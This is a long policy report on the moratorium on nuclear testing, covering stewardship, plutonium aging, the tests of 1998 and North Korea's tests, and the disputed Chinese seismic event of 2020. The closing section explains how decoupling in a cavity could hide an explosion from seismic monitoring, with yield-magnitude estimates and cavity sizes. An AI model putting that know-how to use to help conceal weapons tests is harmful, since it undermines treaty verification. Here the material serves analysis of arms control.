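Clinton also attached six safeguards, which he described as the conditions for American participation. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the text. The United States would run a stewardship programme, maintain modern laboratories that could attract good scientists, and keep a basic ability to resume testing. It would also improve its monitoring of the treaty and its intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. Under the last safeguard, according to the International Information Programs' *Fact Sheet*, an official summary, the president would be prepared, in consultation with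 Congress, to withdraw from the treaty and test if the government could no longer certify the deterrent's safety or reliability. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, a critical account from the 1990s, presents this as a pledge to withdraw, which is stronger than the official wording.

The bargain did not win over the Senate in 1999, but it gave the halt in testing domestic support that the 1958 moratorium had lacked.

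### From inspection to certification

Stewardship begins with surveillance, in which engineers take some warheads out of the stockpile each year, dismantle them and look for corrosion, cracks and parts that no longer perform as designed. They can test most components freely, because detonators, electronics and conventional explosives work without a nuclear reaction. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains American warheads. TASS quotes its head, Brandon Williams, telling the Senate in May 2026 that the agency conducts "more than a thousand" non-explosive tests a year.

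Physicists cannot learn by inspection how old plutonium behaves when explosives crush it, so they study this in subcritical experiments in tunnels under the Nevada test site. They drive plutonium inward with conventional explosives and record its motion. A 2004 experiment called Armando, for example, compared plutonium that engineers had shaped in two ways. The NNSA wants to carry out three of these experiments a year by the end of the decade. A new accelerator, Scorpius, is meant to take X-ray images of plutonium in the last stages of an implosion, but its construction is behind schedule.

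The measurements go into computer models that simulate a warhead from the first detonation to its final yield. To check a model, physicists can run it on a test from, say, the 1970s and compare the result with what the instruments recorded. If the model reproduces the results of many old tests, they have some reason to trust it when a part has aged or changed slightly. In a November 2025 Reuters report, *U.S. not planning nuclear explosions at this time, energy secretary says*, Chiacu quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright saying that the United States can simulate an explosion "incredibly accurately". That accuracy depends on the records of past tests, and more computing power can't replace them.

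Physicists can learn little from old records and plutonium experiments about fusion, which supplies much of the energy of a modern warhead. At the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, 192 laser beams heat and compress a capsule of hydrogen a few millimetres across until its atoms fuse. In December 2022, a capsule released more energy than the lasers had delivered to it for the first time. The facility does not test warheads, but it lets physicists check their models at temperatures and pressures that otherwise occur only in stars and exploding weapons.

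When a component wears out, the laboratories replace it in a life-extension programme. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Annual Report* (2026) describes the W80-4, an updated cruise-missile warhead due to enter production in September 2027. It also covers the W87-1, a land-based missile warhead that is due in 2033 and will be the first modern American warhead made entirely from new parts. Seven such modernisation programmes are under way.

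Each year, the three laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, use this work to assess the stockpile. They report to the president and Congress through the secretaries of energy and defence. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, notes that these reports have found no technical reason to test. Under the 1995 safeguards, a refusal to certify an important warhead would be the formal ground for leaving the halt.

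### The age of the plutonium

The hardest part of a warhead to judge is its pit, a hollow or solid ball of plutonium that conventional explosives compress to start the chain reaction. In a hydrogen bomb, this first stage, called the primary, sets off a second stage that releases most of the energy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that the second stage fails completely if the primary produces too little energy. A small loss of performance in the pit could therefore prevent the warhead from releasing most of its energy.

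Plutonium slowly damages itself as its atoms decay, though some of the damage heals. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government, concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. The average pit is now about 43 years old, according to the campaign group SRS Watch. JASON was more cautious in 2019. In a letter quoted in Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex*, it urged the government to restart pit production "as expeditiously as possible" as insurance against aging.

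The latest review is JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), which Congress ordered. Experiments before 2010 found no decline in the properties that matter for a weapon. Later ones found some changes, in both old plutonium and artificially aged samples. The changes are gradual and "do not call into question present weapons performance". JASON still wants better forecasts of when they might do so, and sets 2035 as the latest date for experiments with the delayed new equipment in Nevada.

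The government has withheld the full report, so outsiders have only the conclusions. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, thinks these may complicate the NNSA's case for large-scale pit production. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) goes further and questions whether the country urgently needs any new pits. JASON recommends establishing a production capacity in case aging becomes a problem. Slow aging matters more to the test halt than the dispute over factories does, because it gives the laboratories time to find and fix a problem. Replacing pits has its own risk, since a new pit may differ slightly from those the United States exploded before 1992, and engineers have to show without a nuclear test that the difference is harmless.

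### Whether the substitute makes restraint cheap

The major powers may have stopped testing because they found a substitute and so lost little by giving it up. Spaulding argues that experiments and computing have largely removed the need for full-scale explosions. The substitute is expensive. The figures here come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

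| NNSA weapons budget | Fiscal 2026, approved | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep and modernisation of warheads | $5.9 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Factories and production, including pits | $5.3 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Research, technology and engineering | $3.3 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Infrastructure, security and other costs | $5.8 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Total (rounded separately) | $20.4 billion | $27.4 billion |

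A separate law provided another $3.9 billion, most of it for 2026. Much of the total would be necessary with or without testing, because even a country that tests has to build and repair warheads. The research budget is closer to the cost of the programme that replaced testing, although it also covers design work. The Arms Control Association estimates that one fully instrumented test would cost several hundred million dollars, so the United States could probably pay for several tests a year with what it spends on research. By not testing, the United States gives up little that it needs militarily, as long as Congress keeps funding the programme.

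The spending has also made the halt harder to reverse. The government stays ready to test mainly through the experiments and staff that this money pays for, and has not funded readiness as a separate programme since 2010. The American Institute of Physics cites Paul Dickman, a retired specialist, who thinks the government has lost some of the expertise a test would require. As the scientific programme has grown, the government has become less able to resume testing, which was the third of Clinton's safeguards.

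Engineers can use simulation to find out whether a warhead works, which removes the technical motive for testing. But a simulation cannot send the political signal that an explosion sends, so the political motive remains. In May 2026 Wright told the Senate that the laboratories and Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile, and then added that there "may be other reasons" for a president to test (Salem 2026, *Wright*).

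### Whom the halt favours

The United States has carried out about 23 tests for every Chinese one. A halt preserves that ratio, and as computers improve, physicists can learn more from the archived measurements of old tests. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that if the United States resumed testing, Russia and China would too, and would catch up. Experts interviewed that month for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed.

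Experience also determines how much a state can learn from a small explosion. According to a 2002 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, an experienced state could use a test of less than a tenth of a tonne of TNT to confirm the design of a simple fission weapon with a yield of around 10 tonnes. A less experienced state could, with difficulty, use a test of that size to check that a warhead would not go off in an accident. To develop hydrogen bombs fully, it would need explosions above 20 kilotons, which nobody could hide. The ban therefore holds newcomers back more than it does the established powers.

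The United States has a stronger technical interest than China in keeping the halt, but that interest does not guarantee that it will. A rule is self-enforcing if a party does better by keeping it, provided that others keep it too, so that nobody has to compel it. On technical grounds, the halt fits this description well for the United States. Successive administrations that disliked the treaty still kept the moratorium, and at his confirmation hearing in April 2025 Williams said that the United States had collected more test data than anyone else and that he "would not advise" testing. But according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*, he added that the decision was above his pay grade. Six months later, President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. A president can see the American interest differently or put a show of strength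 ahead of it.

The claim is weaker for China, which has fewer tests to draw on and is expanding its arsenal, so it would probably learn more from a new series than the United States would. The Soviet Union was also behind when it broke the moratorium in 1961, within three years of its start. Yet China has gone thirty years without an acknowledged test, probably in part because it already has hydrogen bombs that fit on long-range missiles and can build more without testing a new design. In a 2012 study, the National Academy of Sciences counted China among the states with substantial test experience, and China also conducts subcritical experiments.

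China also has more test data than India, which has carried out only three tests, a little as the United States has more than China. An open Chinese test would give India a strong excuse to improve its own hydrogen bomb. This suggests that the halt serves Beijing better than a comparison with Washington alone would imply, though that is an inference from the test counts, since Chinese leaders have not explained their reasoning in public. Concern about India is a weaker reason for China to avoid secret tests, which would not give India that excuse.

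### Old warheads, new designs

Supporters of testing argue that confidence in American weapons must decline because the United States has not exploded one since 1992. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended Trump's order in October 2025 by arguing that war is less likely "if you know what you have and make sure it operates properly". Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that some experts believe only explosions can verify aging warheads. Their concern is reasonable in principle, because models can share a hidden error and an engineer who was 30 at the last American test is now 64.

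The laboratories reply that they understand the weapons better now than when they were testing them. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, endorsed the latest certification in March 2026. A former deputy head of the NNSA, writing in Just Security, saw "no technical or strategic reason" to test. These officials know the evidence, but the laboratories are judging their own work and depend on its funding. JASON's findings therefore carry more weight, although JASON also relies on information from the laboratories. It warned that statistical analysis of historical data can be "difficult, and risky" when the original tests were not designed to reveal a particular effect.

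Testing would remove little of this doubt. American tests did not measure reliability statistically even during the Cold War, and a single explosion today would show only that one warhead of one type worked. Engineers would still need surveillance, experiments and models to find out how aging affects all the others. The evidence so far supports the laboratories' position on existing warheads, and the case for testing them would become serious only if surveillance found a fault that engineers could neither understand nor repair.

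New designs are a harder problem. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2012 that even experienced nuclear states were unlikely to deploy new strategic weapons outside the range of their past tests without several test explosions of more than a kiloton. Wright is more confident, and has suggested that simulations can also predict how changed designs will behave. The two views are compatible for small changes, where a model stays close to cases that physicists have already checked, but they conflict for designs far from anything the United States has exploded.

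American plans may bring that conflict closer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a request of $1.1 billion for the W93, a new submarine warhead, up from $807 million the year before. The Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* reports that the NNSA also intends to demonstrate at least two "novel" weapon systems. A new weapon can rely on old test data if it uses a nuclear design that the United States tested decades ago. With an untested primary, the laboratories would have to accept more uncertainty or ask for a test, and their assurances about today's stockpile would not resolve that uncertainty.

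## How the testing norm survived the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests

The major powers had gone less than two years without a test when India exploded several nuclear devices in May 1998. By then 149 states had signed the CTBT, and most governments shared a norm, an expectation that states should not test whether or not a treaty in force forbade it. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, updated that November, judged that the Indian and Pakistani tests had "shattered" this norm. That judgement was reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong about states' behaviour. No major power responded with an acknowledged test, and neither India nor Pakistan has tested again.

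### The tests of May 1998

India had tested once before, in 1974, and then refrained for 24 years. Its interest in the bomb began with China, which defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon two years later. China afterwards helped Pakistan with nuclear and missile technology. Prime Minister Atal Behari Vajpayee cited this "deteriorating security environment" in a letter to President Clinton. Domestic politics better explains why India tested when it did. Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party, the BJP, had long wanted to test. It led a fragile coalition of 13 parties that had been in office for less than two months, and polls showed that a solid majority of Indians favoured testing. An earlier government had reportedly prepared a test in late 1995 and backed down after American diplomats intervened.

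Pakistan tested 17 days after India's first explosions. Clinton had sent a delegation to talk it out of testing, and the incentives discussed may have included a settlement over American fighter aircraft that Pakistan had never received. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif called the decision to test "inevitable". Pakistan reportedly used a simple design that China had supplied and had tested in 1966, so Pakistani scientists probably had little doubt that the bomb would work. The tests could confirm that Pakistan had manufactured the bomb properly, but their main purpose was to show India that Pakistan had one.

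Both governments seem to have exaggerated. The table compares their claims with seismologists' estimates, mostly from *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998). The upper limit for 13 May and the ranges for Pakistan come from a separate paper by Terry Wallace, who also co-wrote that article. Frontline's *Yields called into question* (1998) describes Wallace's paper.

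| Date in 1998 | State | Devices declared | Declared total yield | Seismic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | India | 3 | About 55 kilotons | About 12 kilotons (possibly 5 to 25) |
| 13 May | India | 2 | 0.7 to 0.8 kilotons | No signal; at most 0.10 to 0.15 kilotons |
| 28 May | Pakistan | 5 | 40 to 45 kilotons | 9 to 12 kilotons |
| 30 May | Pakistan | 1 | 15 to 18 kilotons | 4 to 6 kilotons |

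Counts of these tests vary because many lists count devices fired together as one test. By that count, India has tested three times, including once in 1974, and Pakistan twice.

The estimate for 11 May is uncertain because seismologists had no explosion of known size at the Indian site to compare it with. Indian scientists replied that the waves from the two larger explosions had partly cancelled each other out towards the east and west, making the signal look too weak there. Wallace found no such pattern in the worldwide data. The 1998 signal was only about twice as strong as the signal from India's 1974 test, which implies roughly half the yield India claimed for 1998, even if its figure of 12 kilotons for 1974 is right. For 13 May, the best evidence came from a seismic station at Nilore in Pakistan, 750 kilometres from the Indian site. It recorded nothing, although it could have detected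 an explosion of about ten tonnes in solid rock. Two weeks later, the same station stopped transmitting data two hours before Pakistan's first test.

The gap matters because India said its largest device was a hydrogen bomb. If the seismologists are right, the device probably did not work as intended. In 2000, according to sources listed by Arms Control Wonk (2009), P. K. Iyengar, a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, called for another test because the fusion fuel had not burned. India therefore had a technical reason to resume testing but did not.

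### Resolution 1172 and the American sanctions

The UN Security Council reacted within days. In a statement of 29 May, which appears in Kyodo's *Text of U.N. Security Council resolution on N-tests* (1998), it said the tests were contrary to a "de facto moratorium", although neither country had promised to observe one. On 6 June the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests, demanded that neither country test again, and urged both to join the CTBT and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises only the five major powers as nuclear-weapon states. The resolution also called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, but neither country stopped.

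The resolution contained no economic sanctions. Russia's representative called the sanctions other governments had already imposed unjustified, according to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998). Pakistan's representative called the text an attempt by the five official nuclear powers to legitimise their own arsenals. His complaint had some merit, since those five had carried out some 2,000 tests. Costa Rica, which had co-sponsored the resolution, acknowledged that the Council had not protested against nuclear tests in the past. The Council was ready to do so in 1998, less than two years after China's last test, which shows that the norm had formed only recently and applied unequally.

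The United States imposed sanctions because a 1994 law required Clinton to penalize any country, other than the five recognized nuclear powers, that exploded a nuclear device. He could not waive the penalties on his own. No president had used the provision before. It stopped most aid, all arms sales and government credit, and required the United States to oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank. Japan suspended aid loans to India reportedly worth nearly $1 billion, and several European countries imposed their own penalties.

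Most of the American sanctions did not last. In July 1998, two months after the tests, Congress exempted support for farm exports, and in October it gave Clinton a temporary power to waive other penalties (Grimmett, *Nuclear Sanctions*, 2001). He used it on 1 December, and Congress made it permanent in 1999. The United States needed Pakistan's help after the 11 September attacks, and on 22 September 2001 President George W. Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions on both countries. India's finance minister said that, apart from some defence supplies, the sanctions "had no meaning" for the economy (Wagner, *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan*). Pakistan suffered more, because it owed $32 billion abroad and was close to default.

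### Why India and Pakistan stopped

India announced its testing moratorium before the end of May 1998. It had finished its planned series, and its government said the results would help scientists design other weapons. The smallest devices may also have supplied data for computer simulations. Vajpayee told parliament in August that India could keep its deterrent credible without further tests. This was at least partly a political judgement, because India had exploded five devices in three days, too quickly for scientists to use the results of one to improve the next.

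The moratorium was also useful in negotiations. A government statement of December 1998 in the records of the Rajya Sabha (1998), the upper house of India's parliament, lists it first among the proposals on which India based its talks with the United States. Pakistan announced its own moratorium in June, within two weeks of its last test, and Sharif cited it at the United Nations in September, when his government badly needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund. In November the White House described its relief from sanctions as a response to such steps. In February 1999 India and Pakistan promised each other that they would maintain their moratoria unless "extraordinary events" jeopardised their supreme interests (text in the Peace Agreements Database). That exception closely resembles the withdrawal clause of the CTBT.

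Both prime ministers had also told the United Nations that they were prepared to join the CTBT, but neither country has joined. The US Senate's rejection of the treaty in October 1999 weakened the pressure on them to do so. The tests had contributed to that rejection. They were part of the reason the Senate did not take up the treaty in 1998, and Trent Lott, the majority leader, said they demonstrated "the irrelevance of U.S. action" on it. The tests therefore hurt the treaty's prospects more than they hurt the halt in testing.

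The moratoria have survived serious crises. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, came close to war in 2001 and 2002, and exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025. Neither country tested a nuclear device during any of these crises.

### India's nuclear trade exemption of 2008

A decade after the tests, India's halt to testing became commercially valuable. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 states that coordinated their nuclear exports, had formed in response to India's 1974 test. Since 1992 its rules had barred most nuclear trade with India because India did not allow inspectors into all its nuclear facilities. The Bush administration wanted an exemption so that India could buy foreign reactors and fuel.

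Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and several others wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India to end if India tested again. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) argued that a government serious about its moratorium should not object to this condition, but India did. As a compromise, India's foreign minister issued the *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee 2008), which said that India remained committed to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing". The group approved the exemption the next day, 6 September. The exemption's text, *INFCIRC/734* (Nuclear Suppliers Group 2008), notes the moratorium and other Indian commitments and says that the new policy is based on them.

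Governments interpreted this wording differently. New Zealand expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, while the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission told reporters that his country had "made no legal commitment" (Rediff 2008). Both positions fit the text, which requires members to consult but not to stop trading. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* notes that the group decides by consensus, so a single member could block a collective cut-off. American law, however, ends American trade after an Indian test unless the president intervenes. Kimball (2008) called the exemption a "nonproliferation disaster" but still expected the suppliers to stop trading if India tested.

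India therefore has more to lose from a test than it had in 1998, but it cannot know how much, since France and Russia were both preparing to sell it nuclear technology in 2008 and might want to keep selling after a test. The exemption explains only part of India's restraint. India had already kept its moratorium for ten years without it, and Pakistan, which has received no exemption, has kept its own for as long.

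### North Korea's six tests

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. The yields below are published estimates, which depend partly on assumptions about how deep each device was buried.

| Date | Estimated yield | Security Council response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Less than 1 kiloton | Resolution 1718: bans on trade in major weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods |
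| 25 May 2009 | 2 to 5 kilotons | Resolution 1874: wider arms embargo and cargo inspections |
| 12 February 2013 | 6 to 14 kilotons | Resolution 2094: financial restrictions, including on transfers of cash |
| 6 January 2016 | 6 to 14 kilotons | Resolution 2270: inspection of all cargo and limits on mineral exports |
| 9 September 2016 | 10 to 25 kilotons | Resolution 2321: a cap on coal exports |
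| 3 September 2017 | 140 to 250 kilotons | Resolution 2375: a cap on imports of refined oil and a ban on textile exports |

All six resolutions were unanimous, so China, North Korea's main trading partner, voted for sanctions every time. The Council took five days to adopt a resolution after the 2006 test and 82 days after the September 2016 test. Unlike Resolution 1172, these resolutions imposed binding economic penalties, but North Korea continued testing even as the penalties became harsher.

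More than 20 stations of the CTBT's monitoring network recorded North Korea's first nuclear explosion, although it was tiny compared with earlier tests and only about two-thirds of the network was running. The CTBTO's *Ten years since India and Pakistan conducted nuclear tests* (2008) reports that member states received an automatic analysis within two hours and that the network also detected radioactive gas from the explosion.

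In April 2018, before his first summit with President Trump, Kim Jong Un announced that North Korea no longer needed nuclear tests. The following month, North Korea blew up tunnels at its test site while foreign journalists watched. Like India, it stopped after claiming to have tested a hydrogen bomb, though its last explosion was much larger than any of India's. Kim said at the end of 2019 that he no longer felt bound by the halt. Satellite images showed work to restore the site in 2022, but North Korea has not conducted another nuclear test.

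The Security Council has since become less united. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions the United States had proposed after North Korean missile launches. It was the first time either had blocked sanctions on North Korea since the Council began imposing them in 2006. A seventh North Korean test might therefore bring a weaker response than the first six did.

### How a norm absorbs a violation

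A norm survives a violation when other states keep to it afterwards. This was easier partly because India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed the CTBT. Vajpayee could tell parliament, in a speech reproduced by the Acronym Institute (1998), that India had "not violated any international agreement". If a signatory had tested, the others would have had to ask whether the remaining signatories would keep their commitments. The tests were also easy to detect, unlike very small ones, and almost every government condemned them. In doing so, governments treated the tests as exceptions, and India and Pakistan soon did the same. Vajpayee told the United Nations that, through its moratorium, India had "already accepted the basic obligation of the CTBT".

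Most important, no major power responded by testing. The five powers' restraint depends heavily on each expecting the others not to test. A single American or Chinese test in the summer of 1998 would have given the other four a reason to reconsider. Clinton kept the American moratorium even though India's tests had lifted the legal ban on American testing.

This restraint could mean that the norm was already strong. States with very different interests condemned the tests together, and after 1998 only North Korea tested. It is hard to attribute the restraint to fear of punishment, because India escaped nearly all of its sanctions within just over three years and later gained access to nuclear trade that it had lacked before it tested.

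The alternative explanation is that the major powers held back because the tests did not affect their own deterrents. China is the clearest example. India's defence minister had called China his country's greatest threat, but China already had tested hydrogen bombs that it could deliver by missile, and a few Indian tests did not change that. The Indian tests did affect Pakistan's position, and it responded with its own almost immediately, despite appeals from Clinton and the prospect of sanctions it could hardly afford. The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 also fits this explanation. It survived France's first tests but collapsed when the Soviet Union wanted better warheads, so surviving an outsider's test is weak evidence of what a major power will do when it has its own reasons to test.

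For the major powers, the second explanation is more convincing. The norm probably had more influence on India, which refrained from further tests despite public doubts about its hydrogen bomb. But India also stood to gain loans, diplomatic standing and eventually nuclear fuel by not testing, and the evidence doesn't show whether it held back out of respect for the norm or for the practical benefits of appearing to respect it.

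An open test by the United States, Russia or China would strain the norm against testing much more. All three have signed the CTBT, and each could veto any Security Council resolution against it. Their rivals would also have a military reason to respond, since the new data might lead to better warheads. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* reports that Russia has warned it is ready to test if the United States does. In 1961 the United States responded to a foreign test with its own within about two weeks. It could not do that now and still get useful data, so governments would have more time to stop a new series of tests from spreading.

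## Alleged low-yield tests and the threat to resume testing, 2019 to 2026

North Korea's tests were open and easy to detect. Since 2019 the dispute over testing has been about explosions so small that other governments cannot be sure they took place. The United States has accused Russia and then China of secretly conducting them, and in October 2025 President Trump cited foreign testing when he ordered American tests.

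### What zero yield means

The CTBT does not define the nuclear explosions it forbids. A definition would have needed a threshold, and for much of the negotiations the nuclear powers disagreed about where to set it. They settled on zero yield only after France and the United States, in August 1995, gave up the idea of allowing small explosions, and they did not write this interpretation into the treaty.

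"Zero yield" cannot mean that no atoms split. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, so every experiment with the metal releases a little fission energy. Rodgers and Bermudez point out in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that this constant fission is hard to separate from a self-sustaining chain reaction.

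The standard depends instead on whether the chain reaction grows. Physicists describe this with a multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Suppose 1,000 atoms split in the first round. If *k* is 0.95, about six split 100 rounds later, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.05, about 131,000 split, and the number keeps rising until the material flies apart. In compressed plutonium, 100 rounds take roughly a millionth of a second.

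A subcritical experiment keeps *k* below 1 throughout. In a hydronuclear test, engineers let *k* rise just above 1 for an instant, usually by using less plutonium than a real warhead contains. The nuclear energy released may equal less than a kilogram of TNT, far less than the energy from the conventional explosives that squeeze the metal. The experiments Eisenhower approved in 1959, during the first moratorium, were hydronuclear. The two types of experiment look almost the same from outside the tunnel, because a seismometer picks up only the conventional blast.

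Engineers can also exceed the limit by accident. In December 1957 an American safety test called Coulomb-C unexpectedly released energy equal to 500 tonnes of TNT, and the testers had to evacuate much of the surrounding area. Rodgers and Bermudez think a similar accident could explain a Chinese explosion, if there was one.

Governments may not all interpret the zero-yield standard in the same way. When the first accusations appeared, an advisory group of the CTBTO (2019) insisted that every signatory shares the zero-yield understanding. But the State Department has worried that some nuclear powers might consider very small supercritical tests compatible with their own moratoria. Without a written definition, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is cheating or interpreting the standard differently.

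### The accusations against Russia and China

In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably conducting low-yield tests. The State Department concluded the same year that some Russian activities had failed to meet the zero-yield standard, and it repeated the finding in later reports. Russia denies the allegation. The United States has not published a date, a yield or a seismic record for any Russian test, so nobody outside its intelligence agencies can check the claim.

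The United States was at first more cautious in its case against China. The State Department said in 2019 that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, but did not conclude that it had broken its commitments. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, the United States also complained in its 2020 report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from Chinese seismic stations.

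On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020 (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said China had also prepared for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons" and had muffled its explosions to hide them, but he gave no yield for the 2020 test. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes the speech as the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a CTBT signatory.

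Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave some evidence. He said a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time, about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He later told the Geneva conference that the signal fitted neither an earthquake nor a mining blast, which usually consists of many charges fired in quick succession. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) reports that American officials put the yield at 10 tons.

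Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that China did not comment on the seismic signals.

### What the seismologists found

The Makanchi station belongs to the CTBTO's network, so the organisation could examine the same recording. Its head, Robert Floyd, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. After Yeaw gave the exact time, Floyd (2026) reported two very small events 12 seconds apart and said that their cause could not be determined from the data. The published coordinates of the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. That distance is hard to reconcile with a single explosion, but location estimates for such weak signals can be badly wrong.

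NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so it produces mainly compressional waves, which squeeze the rock as they pass. In an earthquake, rock slips sideways, which usually produces stronger shear waves. The signal had strong compressional waves, which favours an explosion. But NORSAR warned that a natural earthquake can look similar when the evidence comes mostly from one good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

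Small events are also common in the area, so an unexplained tremor there is not unusual. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the CTBTO's recordings for 21 to 23 June, using past events as templates to find similar but weaker signals. The automated search found 30 events in the surrounding region, only one of which was in the official catalogue. Twenty of them occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested mining and other industry. The alleged test falls within the same hours. Kitov did not single out the 09:18 signal, and no analyst had reviewed the search results, so the study provides little evidence about that event.

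Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnels at Lop Nur from March and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. China could still have tested elsewhere on the large site, or underground without leaving visible traces.

The public evidence makes a small explosion plausible but does not show that it was nuclear. Investigators cannot tell from seismic waves whether the explosive was plutonium or TNT. They would need radioactive gas or particles, or secret intelligence from inside the Chinese programme. DiNanno's claim to know why the Chinese army hid the test implies that the US government has such intelligence, but the government has published none.

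### How a cavity hides an explosion

Floyd (2026) says in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network can identify nuclear explosions with yields of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It often detects much smaller events, as it did in June 2020, but cannot identify them. The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw quotes Floyd as "way less confident" below 500 tonnes.

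A state can weaken the signal further by decoupling, or setting off the device in the middle of a large cavity. When a device touches the surrounding rock, the shock crushes it and drives strong waves outwards. In a cavity, the hot gas expands first and presses on the walls over a much larger area. If the pressure is low enough, the rock springs back instead of breaking, and far less energy travels away as seismic waves. The United States demonstrated this in 1966 with the Sterling test in a Mississippi salt dome.

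The effect can be estimated with a formula that seismologists fitted to Soviet tests in the hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

For an explosion of 300 tonnes (0.3 kilotons), the logarithm is about −0.52 and the magnitude is about 4.1. A cavity that reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 30 makes the explosion look like one of 10 tonnes (0.01 kilotons), for which the logarithm is −2 and the magnitude is 2.95. The table shows the same calculation for other reductions. The reduction factors for rock and salt come from a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study that Liang cites, and those for tunnels come from Kitov.

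| Where a 300-tonne device explodes | Reduction in apparent yield | Apparent yield | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in hard rock | None | 300 tonnes | 4.1 |
| In a long, tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 30 to 60 tonnes | 3.3 to 3.5 |
| In a large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 7.5 to 15 tonnes | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| In a salt cavity (best result on record) | 70 times | 4 tonnes | 2.7 |

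The magnitudes are approximate because the Soviet tests were mostly far larger. Still, the formula gives 2.95 for 10 tonnes, close to the 2.75 that American officials give for that yield. Kitov estimates that the official catalogue for this region is complete above about magnitude 4.0, so an undisguised 300-tonne test would probably have appeared in it, but a decoupled one could easily have been missing.

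A signal that looks like a 10-tonne explosion could come from an explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes in a rock cavity, which would match DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". It could equally come from 10 tonnes of ordinary explosive packed into rock. The signal alone does not show which occurred, so the larger figure depends on other evidence that China used a cavity.

The effectiveness of decoupling also depends on the type of rock. Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nur as a salt lake well suited to decoupling, but Liang notes that China's known tests there were in granite or other rock, where the method works less well.

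Decoupling is difficult in practice. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The necessary volume grows in proportion to the yield, so 300 tonnes would need a radius of about 13 metres. Miners would have to remove some 10,000 cubic metres of rock, enough to fill four Olympic swimming pools, without being detected by satellite. Radioactive gas can also seep out through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. And the engineers cannot be certain beforehand how much the cavity will muffle the explosion, so they risk detection if it muffles less than they hoped.

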